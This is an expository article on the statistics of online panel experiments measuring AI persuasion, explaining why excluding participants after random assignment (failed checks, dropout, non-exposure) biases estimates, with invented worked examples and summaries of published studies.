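# Measuring the Persuasive Effect of AI Messages in Online Panel Experiments

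## How an online experiment on AI persuasion works

Researchers estimate how far AI-written messages and chatbots change what people think and do mainly by running randomised experiments on online panels. An online panel is a pool of people who take surveys for pay, such as Prolific, CloudResearch Connect or Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the basic design, a computer randomly assigns participants to a treatment group, which receives a persuasive message or talks with a persuasive chatbot, or a control group, which receives something neutral or nothing. The researchers then compare the two groups' answers or actions. These experiments have become much more common since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* and found that most experiments expose each participant to a single kind of persuasion and measure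 the effect immediately afterwards; few follow up with participants weeks later.

The comparison is simple arithmetic. Much of the difficulty is in deciding whose data to include, because some participants do not read the questions, leave halfway, or never open the message, and some may be bots. Whether a researcher can safely exclude these participants depends largely on whether the reason for excluding them arose before or after they were randomly assigned to a group.

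### One participant's path through a study

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful example, an experiment in which chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare.

A participant finds the study on Prolific, reads what it involves, and consents. In this case, the study was open to fluent English speakers aged 18 or over living in the UK, and it paid about £12 an hour. Athey and Imbens (2016) point out in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* that people who agree to take part may not resemble those who refuse, so the result applies most directly to those who agreed.

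A typical study next applies two filters, a bot screen and an attention check. For the bot screen, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used Cloudflare Turnstile, a web tool that tries to tell human visitors from automated programs. An attention check is a question that tests whether a participant is reading, whatever the treatment. It may, for example, include an instruction to tick a particular answer. Participants then answer baseline questions. In the petition study, these covered demographics and, on seven-point scales, support for the petition and for the organisation behind it. Baseline answers make the later comparison more precise and let researchers check that the groups started out alike.

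The computer then made a random draw, called assignment, which put about one participant in five in the control group. The draw also determined which of eight petitions the participant would discuss and which AI model they would discuss it with.

After assignment, the participant chats with the model for two to ten turns; the average conversation lasted about five turns and seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model is instructed to get the participant's signature without revealing that aim. In the control group, it discusses a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics. A neutral chat is a better baseline than no chat because both groups then spend time with a chatbot and differ mainly in the content of the conversation. The participant then answers the attitude questions again and gets the chance to sign. Finally, the researchers debrief the participant by explaining what the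 study was about, which matters more here than in most surveys because the chatbot concealed its purpose.

A post-treatment variable is anything measured after assignment that the treatment could have changed. Examples include the outcome, whether the participant finished the survey, how long they stayed in the chat, and whether they passed a check placed after the message. For exclusions, the relevant time is when the participant gave the answer, not when the researcher deletes the record. If someone fails an attention check before assignment, the treatment cannot have caused the failure, so the researcher can remove that person even weeks later without biasing the comparison.

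Studies differ in how many participants they lose before and after randomisation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a warning makes people harder for a chatbot to persuade. They recruited 2,361 people on CloudResearch Connect for their first experiment. Before randomisation, 312 failed attention and bot checks and 36 left. Another 21 left afterwards, which gave a final sample of 1,992. Their second experiment lost 204 people before randomisation and 135 after it, or one in ten of those randomised. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues start their count at randomisation. They randomised 8,412 people in their first experiment, of whom 339 did not finish and 73 were removed for failing the attention check, leaving 8,000.

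### What researchers measure

An attitude is a person's stance towards an issue, usually recorded as a rating. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for instance, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) averaged three ratings from 0 to 100 for each policy. A stated intention is what people say they will do, such as sign, buy or vote. Observed behaviour is what the researcher then sees them do.

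The petition study shows how much saying you want to sign and actually signing can differ. After the chat, participants said whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could open a signing page, where they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, so someone who said yes but stopped at the email address was recorded as not having signed.

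Donation measures also range from hypothetical to real. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), an experiment on chatbots with different personalities, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. That seems closer to a stated intention than to behaviour. In the last of the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus, a small sum but one they would otherwise have kept.

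Noels and colleagues treat hypothetical intentions as the weaker measure because they can be poor predictors of what people actually do. They are even more cautious about ratings of how convincing a message seems, since a reader may rate an argument as strong without changing their view at all. Attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour either. In the petition study, the chatbot versions that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures.

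### Potential outcomes and the random draw

A participant who reads an AI-written appeal and signs might have signed anyway, so the signature alone does not show that the appeal caused it. Statisticians express this with two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is what the person would do in the treatment group, and Y(0) is what they would do in the control group. The effect on that person is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, describes the basic obstacle that researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for any one person.

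Asking the same person before and after the message cannot by itself show that the message persuaded them. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot argued against whatever view the participant had first expressed, unless that view was near the middle of the scale. Someone who happened to give an unusually high first answer would tend to give a lower second one even without a chatbot, and that drop would look like persuasion. Orchinik and Rand therefore rely on the comparison between randomised groups and do not treat the change from before to after as a clean causal estimate.

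An experiment can estimate the average effect over many people, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how people end up in each group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) shows this with a simulation of 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcomes by about 0.5 on average. A perfect doctor, who knows each patient's outcome with and without treatment, treats only the patients whom the treatment will not harm. The treated patients then do better than the untreated by 2.17, so a treatment that is harmful on average appears to be beneficial. A doctor who assigns treatment by coin flip gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true effect. Letting people choose whether to read a political appeal is more like the perfect doctor's selection than the coin flip, because their choice is probably related to their prior interest in the cause.

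Random assignment works because it doesn't depend on the potential outcomes. Every participant has the same chance of being assigned to the treatment group, so that group provides a random sample of everyone's Y(1), and the control group provides a random sample of everyone's Y(0). The difference between the group means is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average effect, which means that its average over all possible assignments equals that effect.

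Random assignment can still, by chance, put more strong supporters in one group than in the other. Some researchers limit this by sorting similar people into blocks before randomising. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) grouped participants into blocks of 20 with similar prior attitudes and habits, then randomised within each block. They excluded 36 people who did not fit into a full block, which did not bias the comparison because it happened before randomisation.

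The argument also depends on two assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee. The first is that a participant's outcome does not depend on anyone else's assignment. This would be false if a participant posted the appeal on a forum for panel workers and members of the control group read it there. The second is that the treatment is one well-defined thing. This is harder to satisfy with chatbots because no two conversations are the same, but a researcher can do so by defining the treatment as assignment to a given model with given instructions, whatever the model then writes.

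### The petition example

This example is invented and uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check. A researcher recruits 4,000 panel members and randomly assigns half to a treatment group and half to a control group. The researcher offers the treatment group an AI-written appeal to sign a petition and offers the control group a neutral text. Everyone then has the chance to sign the petition.

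Of these people 60% are readers, who open whatever they are offered, and 40% are skippers, who open nothing. Without the appeal, 20% of readers and 5% of skippers sign. The appeal raises signing among readers by 5 percentage points, to 25%. It does nothing to skippers, who never see it. Leaving aside the luck of the draw, the groups look like this:

| | People in each group | Signatures, control group | Signatures, treatment group |
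|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1,200 | 240 (20%) | 300 (25%) |
| Skippers | 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 280 (14%) | 340 (17%) |

The intent-to-treat effect (ITT) is the difference in average outcome between everyone assigned to treatment and everyone assigned to control. Here it is 17% minus 14%, or 3 points. In terms of potential outcomes, if the appeal puts nobody off, the 4,000 people include 560 who would sign in either group, 3,320 who would sign in neither, and 120 (3%) who would sign only if offered the appeal. Researchers can calculate the size of this last group from the two group averages, but they can't identify its members.

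The ITT measures the effect of *offering* the appeal. It is smaller than the 5-point effect on readers because 40% of the treatment group never opened the text (0.6 × 5 = 3). The 5-point figure is the complier average causal effect (CACE), the average effect on people who receive the message if assigned to it and not otherwise. Researchers can estimate it without discarding any participants. Dilution this large is realistic. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, only 60% of the treatment group had a conversation in which the chosen topic came up.

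A real trial of this size would rarely produce exactly 3 points. The standard error describes how far the estimate typically strays from the true effect from one random draw to another. To estimate it, a researcher divides the variance of the outcome in each group by the number of people in that group, adds the two results and takes the square root. For a yes/no outcome the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who sign:

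√(0.17 × 0.83 / 2,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0114, or 1.14 points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 0.8 to 5.2 points. So the trial would probably detect that the appeal works, but the size of the effect would remain quite uncertain. The formula slightly overstates the standard error because it ignores that the appeal affects some people and not others, which nobody can observe directly. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) offers a correction for yes/no outcomes. In the petition example, it would lower the standard error to about 1.11 points, which makes little difference.

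To compare effects on petition signing with effects on a five-point attitude scale, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome. The SD of signing in the control group is √(0.14 × 0.86), or 0.347, so the 3-percentage-point ITT is about 0.09 SD. Velez and colleagues report an ITT of 0.034 SD (standard error 0.018), which they translate into 0.05 points on their five-point scale. They used the SD among participants outside the treatment group, whereas Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues divided changes in attitude by the SD of the baseline answers. The choice of SD matters because the same change looks larger in a sample with unusually uniform opinions.

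The ITT in the petition example uses all 4,000 people. In practice the analysed sample can come to differ from the randomised one in four ways:

- **Failed checks.** The researcher removes people who fail an attention check, or a manipulation check, which is a question after the treatment that tests whether the participant noticed or understood it.
- **Dropout.** Participants leave after assignment and before giving an outcome. Researchers call this attrition, and it is differential when the rates or the kinds of people lost differ between the groups.
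- **Suspected bots.** The researcher removes records that look like the work of an AI agent, meaning software driven by a language model that completes a survey with no human answering.
- **Non-exposure.** The researcher removes people who never received the message. An exposed-only analysis keeps only participants recorded as having received the treatment.

Any of these can bias the estimate if it happens after the draw and the treatment influences who remains. Non-exposure can bias it even when the treatment doesn't influence anyone's choice to read. In the petition example, the researcher could use the server log to identify the 800 people in the treatment group who never opened the appeal. If the researcher deleted them, the 800 skippers in the control group would still be in the data.

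## Why dropping participants after random assignment biases the result

Once the researcher drops the people who skipped the appeal, the treatment group contains only readers, while the control group still includes people who would have skipped it. Readers sign more often even without an appeal, so the two groups would differ even if the appeal did nothing.

### Exposed-only comparisons in the petition example

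Suppose the appeal persuades nobody. Readers in the treatment group then sign at their usual rate of 20%, while 14% of the control group signs. A researcher who compares the two would find a false gain of 6 percentage points. If the appeal instead raises signing among readers by 5 points, to 25%, the same comparison gives 11 points, the real 5 plus the false 6.

Comparing readers with skippers inside the treatment group is worse, even though the researcher offered both the same appeal. It gives 25% minus 5%, or 20 points, which is four times the real effect on readers. This comparison is biased because the computer randomized only who went into the treatment group, and participants then chose whether to read.

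A researcher could also ignore the original groups and count everyone who did not see the appeal as a control. *Post-treatment problems* (Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre, 2025) discusses this "as-treated" analysis alongside the "per-protocol" analysis, which keeps the original groups but drops anyone who departed from the assigned condition. In the petition example, nobody in the control group can see the appeal, so the per-protocol analysis drops nobody from that group and gives the 11 points above. The as-treated analysis compares the 1,200 people who saw the appeal with the other 2,800, of whom 320 (11.4%) sign, and gives 13.6 points.

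| Comparison | Result if the appeal does nothing | Result if it adds 5 points among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in treatment v. everyone in control (ITT) | 0 | 3 |
| Treated readers v. everyone in control | 6 | 11 |
| Treated readers v. everyone who did not see the appeal | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| Readers v. skippers within treatment | 15 | 20 |

In each of the lower three rows, the last figure is the true 5 points plus the difference the same comparison would show if the appeal had no effect. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017) similarly splits the gap between people who saw an advert and people who did not into the effect on those who saw it and selection bias, which is the difference between how the two groups would have behaved if neither had seen it.

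Advertising also offers some evidence on how hard this bias is to remove afterwards, because researchers can sometimes check other methods against advertisers' randomised trials. *Close Enough?* (2022) used such trials to test a method that matches people who saw an advert with similar people who did not. Matching came closer to the trial result than the raw comparison did in roughly 80% to 87% of trials, depending on the type of outcome, but overall it removed the selection bias rather poorly. A panel study that asks a handful of background questions will probably have less data to match on than an advertising platform.

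### Breaking the bias into parts

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) derive a more general form of the bias in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. Conditioning on a variable means using it to decide which participants to compare, either by dropping some of them or by controlling for the variable in a regression. They found that nearly half of the experimental articles in three leading political science journals conditioned on something the treatment could have changed.

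Their derivation begins with a simple model of the outcome:

y = a + τT + βx + γu

Here y is the outcome, and T is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group. The researcher conditions on x, such as whether a person passed a check, while u represents unmeasured causes, such as how much a person already cares about the issue. The coefficients τ, β and γ are the effects of T, x and u on y, and a is a constant.

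Now take the average of y among the treated people who remain in the analysis, and do the same for the controls who remain. Write x̄₁ and ū₁ for the averages of x and u among the treated, and x̄₀ and ū₀ for the averages among the controls. Subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's removes a and leaves

difference = τ + β(x̄₁ − x̄₀) + γ(ū₁ − ū₀).

The difference a researcher observes is the true effect, plus a term for imbalance in x, plus a term for imbalance in the unmeasured causes. If the researcher measured x before assignment and drops nobody afterwards, randomisation makes both imbalance terms zero on average. If the researcher drops everyone who failed a check, everyone left has the same value of x, so the term for x is zero, but the term for the unmeasured causes generally isn't.

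(There is a complication when the treatment changes x and x in turn changes the outcome. Part of the treatment's effect then runs through x, and τ is only the rest of it. Montgomery and colleagues mostly set β to zero, which leaves the trouble with u in plain view.)

Dropping participants based on a variable measured after treatment can leave the groups unbalanced on other traits that affect the outcome, because that variable usually depends on both the treatment and those traits. Montgomery and colleagues imagine a civics class that makes students more interested in politics but has no effect on whether they vote. After the class, a researcher measures interest and keeps only the students with low interest. The control group still includes many students from moderately well-off families, but the class has raised the interest of similar students in the treatment group, so they are dropped.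 The treated students who remain are mostly the poorest, who were least likely to vote anyway, so the class appears to reduce turnout.

To illustrate the size of the bias with invented numbers, suppose family status is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations (SD). Without the class, students count as interested if their status is more than 1 SD above average, while with the class they only need to be above average. The status of low-interest students then averages −0.80 in the treatment group and −0.29 in the control group. If each SD of status adds 10 percentage points to turnout, comparing only these students makes the class appear to lower turnout by about 5 points.

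Keeping only the high-interest students instead also gives a biased result. Their average status is 0.80 in the treatment group and 1.53 in the control group, because the class has brought in students who would not otherwise have qualified. Among these students, the class appears to lower turnout by about 7 points. The class looks harmful in both halves of the sample, although it changed nobody's vote. Controlling for interest in a regression would give a weighted average of these two biased estimates.

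Both errors are negative only because of what the examples assume. If the class had put students off politics, or if richer students voted less, the same exclusions would have produced a false gain. The error in the petition example can also change sign. Suppose the skippers are committed supporters who feel no need to read another appeal, and 30% of them sign, while only 10% of readers would sign without the appeal. The control group then signs at 18%. If the appeal raises signing among readers to 15%, an exposed-only analysis would make it appear to lower signing by 3 percentage points.

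The size of the bias is also unknown. It depends on how strongly the unmeasured causes affect the outcome and how unevenly the exclusion has spread them across the groups. In the original petition example, being a reader adds 15 points to the outcome, and the share of readers is 100% in one group and 60% in the other, so the bias is 15 × 0.4 = 6 points. The calculation is easy here because the example is invented and u is known, but nobody has measured u in a real study. The error in a yes/no outcome cannot exceed 100 percentage points, but that limit offers little reassurance when the effects of interest are around 3 points.

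The formula does not include the number of participants, so a larger study does not reduce the bias. If the appeal has no effect, comparing 1,200 treated readers with 2,000 controls still gives an estimate of 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.3 to 8.7. With ten times as many people, the interval runs from about 5.1 to 6.9. The additional 36,000 participants make the estimate more precise, but it is still 6 points too high.

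### When different people fail in each group

Dropping participants who fail a check can also bias the result, though less obviously than dropping those who were not exposed to their text. Both groups answer a question about the text they received, and the researcher drops those who fail from both. Even if a quarter of each group fails, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, analyse this by giving each person two potential check results, just as each person has two potential outcomes. One is whether they would pass if assigned to treatment, and the other is whether they would pass if assigned to control. There are therefore four types of people: those who would pass in either group, only in the treatment group, only in the control group, or in neither.

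A researcher who drops participants for failing a check presumably wants the effect on the people who would pass in either group. Statisticians call groups defined by their potential responses principal strata. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) explains that an effect within a principal stratum is a causal effect because it compares the same set of people under two conditions. But the researcher can't tell who would pass in either group, because a participant who passes in the treatment group might have failed in the control group.

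If assignment changes nobody's pass or fail result, everyone who passes would also have passed in the other group. The participants left in the treatment and control groups after dropping failures are then random samples of the same set of people, so the difference between their average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the effect on that set. This effect may differ from the effect on all participants.

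The petition example meets this condition if the server also logs who opened the neutral text. Comparing people who read the appeal with people who read the neutral text then gives 25% minus 20%, the correct 5 points. This works because, in the example, anyone who would open one text would also open the other. If the appeal had a gripping title and the neutral text was called "Recycling in your area", different people might open each.

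A check placed before assignment guarantees that the condition holds, but equal failure rates on a check placed after assignment do not. The table below shows why, with another version of the petition trial. Each group again has 2,000 people, the appeal again does nothing, and 14% of each group signs. This time the researcher asks a question about the text and drops everyone who gets it wrong.

| Type of person | Number in each group | Share who sign | Kept in treatment group? | Kept in control group? |
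|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass in either group | 1,200 | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Would pass only in treatment | 300 | 25% | Yes | No |
| Would pass only in control | 300 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Would fail in both | 200 | 5% | No | No |

Exactly 500 people fail in each group, which leaves 1,500 in each. Of those, 255 sign in the treatment group (17%) and 195 sign in the control group (13%). The researcher finds an effect of 4 points, about three standard errors from zero, although the true effect is zero. Perhaps the people in the second row care about the cause, so they read the appeal closely but skim a text about something else. They make up a fifth of those kept in the treatment group, and the people in the third row make up a fifth of those kept in the control group. The 20-point gap between the signing rates in these two rows produces the 4-point error.

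Aronow and colleagues prove the point with a more extreme hypothetical example. A third of the people in each group fail the manipulation check and the treatment has no effect, but dropping those who fail creates a difference of one half on an outcome that runs from 0 to 1. In their own survey experiment on nuclear weapons, similar shares of participants failed the check in two conditions (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first and 63.7% in the second.

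Prior beliefs are one reason this can happen. In *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, Varaine (2022) gave people a made-up news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then asked which it had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already thought about the economy. Dropping those who answered wrongly would tend to leave more pessimists in one group and more optimists in the other. The same could happen with a chatbot that argues for or against a policy, if participants who dislike its conclusion are more likely to misremember it.

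If the pass rates differ, assignment must have changed whether some people passed. Hazlett and colleagues give a formula for the simpler case in which the treatment can help people pass but never makes them fail. The table fits this case if the 300 people in its third row are moved to the fourth, so that they fail in both groups. The treatment group still keeps 1,500 people, 17% of whom sign, but the control group keeps only the 1,200 who would always pass, 15% of whom sign. The false effect of 2 percentage points equals the share of passing treated people who passed because of the treatment (a fifth), multiplied by the 10-point gap between their signing rate and that of the people who would always pass.

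Aronow and colleagues ran simulations in which the treatment had no effect, and the bias grew with the failure rate, the difference in outcomes between people who would pass only in one group and people who would pass only in the other, and how weakly passing in one group predicts passing in the other. Only the failure rate is directly visible in the data, but it still helps readers judge a study, because a check that 2% of participants fail can usually bias the result much less than one that 30% fail.

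Researchers often report a test of whether exclusions differ between groups. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion by a voice-based AI, 870 participants passed an attention check before treatment, and 616 were in the final analysis. Most of the other 254 left, but the researchers removed some, including nine who failed a second attention check and 14 who never answered the AI agent. The researchers tested whether the rate of loss differed across the four conditions (p = 0.064) and concluded that dropout did not appear systematically related to condition.

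I think that conclusion is too strong for this evidence, even before considering who was lost. A p-value of 0.064 is just above the usual threshold, and failing to detect a difference does not show there is none. A test of rates would also have missed the problem in the table above entirely. Comparing the remaining participants on age, sex and baseline attitudes is a better test because it can catch some changes in who is left. But Aronow and colleagues show that it too can only reveal a problem, never rule one out, since the groups might match on everything measured and differ on something else.

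The criterion for dropping people can also differ between groups. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) asked two groups to discuss an issue with a chatbot and a control group to write down its own reflections. The researchers dropped people whose chat messages or notes averaged fewer than 40 characters, along with those who gave incomplete responses. Someone who types short replies to a chatbot may write a long note when alone, so the rule could remove different kinds of people from each group. The groups shrank only from 89, 88 and 89 people to 83, 84 and 82, which limits the likely bias. Still, in groups this small, losing a few people can affect the result.

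Moving the attention check before random assignment keeps the groups comparable, but it has drawbacks. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that questions asked before a treatment can change how people react to it. This is more of a concern for a question about nuclear disarmament than for an instruction to tick "strongly agree". Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024) emphasise in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* that screening also changes whom the result describes.

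Passing a check is an imperfect measure of attention, because some inattentive people pass by luck and some attentive people slip up. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, simulated experiments in which analysing only those who passed three checks gave a substantially wrong estimate of the effect on attentive people, even though the treatment could not affect attention. In their simulation, luck in passing was related to the size of the treatment effect, which may or may not be true of real checks. Dropping people who fail an early check does not bias the estimate for those who pass, but how well that estimate describes attentive people depends on the quality of the check.

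### The case for excluding people who did not read

Researchers who exclude non-readers usually do so for the sensible reason that non-readers dilute the effect. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* (Kane, Velez and Barabas, 2023) describes inattention as a measurement error, because the data record a person as treated when the treatment never really reached them.

The effect on readers may also be the more useful number. The share of paid panel members who open an appeal is a poor predictor of how many people would open it in their own inbox. Someone predicting the effect of an AI-written campaign might prefer to know the message's effect on readers, then estimate separately how many people will read it.

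This much of the argument survives. The ITT really does understate the effect on readers, and wanting to know the larger number is reasonable.

Deleting people who skipped the appeal is not a sound way to estimate its effect on those who read it. The ITT estimate misses the 5-point effect on readers by 2 points, while the exposed-only comparison misses it by 6. If the appeal had no effect, the ITT estimate would correctly average zero, but the exposed-only comparison would still be off by 6 points. If being offered the appeal does not affect people who skip it, a researcher can estimate the effect on readers by dividing the 3-point ITT estimate by the 60% who read the appeal, which gives 5 points and keeps all 4,000 people in the analysis.

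Medical researchers have long argued about whether to exclude patients who don't take their assigned treatment. The Coronary Drug Project tested several heart drugs, including clofibrate, against a placebo. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of patients in both the clofibrate and placebo groups took less than 80% of their pills, and five-year mortality was 20.0% on clofibrate and 20.9% on placebo. Patients who took their placebo reliably survived better than those who did not, probably because the two sets of patients differed in other ways. Better survival among patients who took clofibrate reliably would therefore not be enough to show that the drug helped them.

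Many researchers took this as proof that only the ITT can be trusted, but Murray and Hernán (2018) argue in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* that researchers can validly adjust for adherence. They weight patients according to their estimated probability of taking the pills. This works to the extent that the researchers have measured the causes that would otherwise be part of u in the earlier formula. A trial that follows patients for years may have recorded many of them. A ten-minute panel survey that asks for age, sex, education and one prior opinion probably has not recorded why one person read the appeal and another closed it.

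## Attention and manipulation checks in real experiments

A survey can include questions that identify some of the participants who are not reading. Researchers use several kinds of check, and participants can fail some of them for reasons that have little to do with attention.

### What each kind of check measures

An instructed-response item is an instruction, placed among ordinary questions, to give a particular answer, such as "strongly agree". It mainly measures whether someone reads each line. A person who clicks at random on a seven-point scale will still pass one time in seven.

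A trap question hides an instruction in a longer text above a question that looks normal. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) used one in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, which tested whether a tutorial about language models makes people harder for a chatbot to persuade. An introductory paragraph told participants to answer "three" to a question about living in large cities, then add three and give the result as their next answer. Someone clicking at random would pass one time in 49. But someone who skipped the introduction and answered every question carefully would also fail, so a trap question partly measures patience with instructions.

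Most manipulation checks are recall checks, which are questions about the material itself. They test attention, memory and understanding together. Participants usually pick from a few options, but *Text-as-data approach for using open-ended responses as manipulation checks* proposes scoring what they write in their own words about the treatment. This gives a continuous measure of attention instead of a pass or a fail, though participants still answer after seeing the treatment.

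Timers record how long someone spends on a page. They can identify people who could not have read it, but someone who spent a long time on the page may have been doing something else. Times are also hard to compare between groups. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people on Prolific a mock page of search results about a health topic, in most cases with an AI-written summary added. People spent an average of 86 seconds on the page without a summary and between 95 and 103 seconds on the versions with one. These differences were not statistically significant, and individual times varied greatly. Still, a page with more text takes longer to read, so the same minimum time would be a stricter test in one group than in the other.

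The last kind is a practice passage, or mock vignette, which Kane, Velez and Barabas proposed as an alternative to the others. Before the experiment begins, everyone reads the same short text about a policy and answers factual questions about it, so the treatment cannot affect the answers. This is also closer to the task that follows than ticking a box on instruction is. When Kane, Velez and Barabas repeated several experiments with national samples, treatment effects were larger among people who did better on the practice passage, and scores on the passage predicted this difference slightly better than other measures of attention did. This supports the measure, because a message should have more effect on people who read it. But attention may not explain the whole difference, since people who do well on a reading test may also differ in education or interest in politics.

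### Pass rates and who remains

Pass rates depend heavily on how hard the question is. Orchinik and Rand lost 13% of their recruits to attention and bot checks before randomisation. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) excluded only 19 of 489 people (3.9%) for failing a recall question or answering implausibly fast. The recall question listed four abilities and asked which two had appeared in the survey. The wrong options were solving a Rubik's cube and riding a bike, so most people who had looked at the survey could probably work out the answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 387 people (19%) gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary.

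A low failure rate can also hide a good deal of guessing. Someone guessing at random would pass the check used by Chen and colleagues one time in six, and would be right about the AI summary half the time. (AI agents can pass many checks too, which is a separate problem.)

Using more checks makes it harder for inattentive participants to pass by luck, but it also excludes more attentive ones. If an attentive participant has a 5% chance of failing each check, independently of the others, then excluding anyone who fails any of six checks would remove about 26% of attentive participants.

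Respondents who fail attention checks also tend to be younger and less educated than those who pass. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* cites Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances (2014) for the finding that less-educated respondents pay less attention to question wording. Suppose 40% of recruits have degrees, and 90% of graduates pass a check but only 70% of everyone else does. Graduates would then make up 46% of those who remain. If AI-written messages work better or worse on people with less education, strict screening will give a poor estimate of the effect on the public.

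Aronow and colleagues describe two ways to use checks without excluding anyone. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko made inattentive participants repeat a trap question until they read it properly. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances treat attention as a continuum and suggest reporting the result at each level.

### How common exclusion after treatment is

Montgomery and colleagues' figure of nearly half refers to 35 of the 75 articles with experiments (46.7%) that the three journals published from 2012 to 2014. Sixteen of the 35 only controlled for a post-treatment variable, 11 only dropped participants because of one, and eight did both.

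The share of experiments that dropped people for failing a check is smaller than the 46.7%. Nineteen of the 75 articles (about a quarter) lost or dropped participants after treatment. In six of them, participants left the study. In the other 13, researchers excluded people for reasons such as failing a manipulation or attention check or not following the assigned treatment. More worryingly, nine articles conditioned on a variable that their own results showed the treatment had affected.

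Aronow and colleagues searched for studies that excluded participants based on manipulation checks and similar questions, and confirmed 59 articles and 36 dissertations across the social sciences. The practice is therefore widespread, but the search doesn't show how common it is because they did not count the experiments that kept everyone. *To be or not to be in the sample* (2020) describes disagreement in accounting too, where some researchers remove people who fail the checks in order to gain statistical power, while others keep them to protect the randomisation.

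### The same data with and without exclusions

Montgomery and colleagues ran an experiment to show how much conditioning on an answer given after the treatment can change a result. They recruited 1,234 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them a short biography of Allison Eid, then a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For the treatment group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then said how likely they would be to vote to keep her in her job, on a four-point scale, and afterwards rated how liberal or conservative she was. The researchers used this rating to calculate how far each participant's ideology was from Eid's.

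| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Everyone who gave an outcome | −0.21 (−0.30 to −0.13) |
| Controlling for ideological distance from Eid | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |
| Only people who placed themselves close to Eid | +0.26 (0.13 to 0.38) |
| Only people who placed themselves further away | −0.46 (−0.57 to −0.35) |

The endorsement led participants to rate Eid as about one point more conservative on a seven-point scale. The people who felt close to her were therefore more conservative in the treatment group than in the control group (4.6 versus 3.7 on the same scale). The third row compares fairly conservative people who heard about Trump with more centrist people who did not. Some of the positive effect may be real, since conservatives may well have liked the endorsement, but the experiment cannot show how much.

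Researchers could easily make the same mistake with chatbots. Participants who have been persuaded may rate the chatbot as more trustworthy. Comparing treatment with control only among people who trust the chatbot would therefore confuse the effect of the conversation with differences between the people in the two groups.

Montgomery and colleagues also re-analysed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber in which one player, the authority, could penalise others for not contributing to a common pot. The treatments varied whether the authority earned a fixed salary or a share of the penalties, and how much the other players could see. The original analysis excluded groups in which the authority had targeted a player who contributed when someone else had not. Such targeting might mean that someone misunderstood the game, but the treatments could also affect whom the authority targeted.

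With these groups excluded, the estimated effect of paying the authority from penalties when players had full information shrank from −1.06 to −0.66 on the study's scale. The estimated effect of limiting information under a fixed salary grew from −0.58 to −0.74. With controls for earlier behaviour, it was −0.72 and statistically significant at the usual threshold. I would not make too much of the growth in the second effect, which is small compared with the standard error of about 0.4. But the results show that an exclusion can determine whether a paper reports a significant effect, and that the same exclusion can shrink one effect while enlarging another.

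### When the check measures something else

Aronow and colleagues repeated a 2013 study by Press, Sagan and Valentino on whether Americans object to using nuclear weapons on principle. Participants read an article about an Al Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory. The article described a nuclear strike as 90% effective and a conventional strike as 90%, 70% or 45% effective, depending on the condition. Participants then had to say whether the article gave nuclear weapons no advantage, a moderate one or a large one. The original researchers dropped those who answered wrongly.

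Aronow and colleagues recruited 2,733 people on Mechanical Turk, did not tell them whether they had passed the check, and collected everyone's answers. They then weighted the sample to resemble the original one. When they dropped the people who failed, support for a nuclear strike rose in steps as the conventional option got worse, much as in the original study. When they kept everyone, support was nearly the same in the 70% and 45% conditions. Many of the people who failed had apparently read the article but considered a fall from 90% to 70% large, whereas the researchers had labelled it moderate. They also responded to the fall as if it were large, so excluding them removed part of the effect the study was designed to measure.

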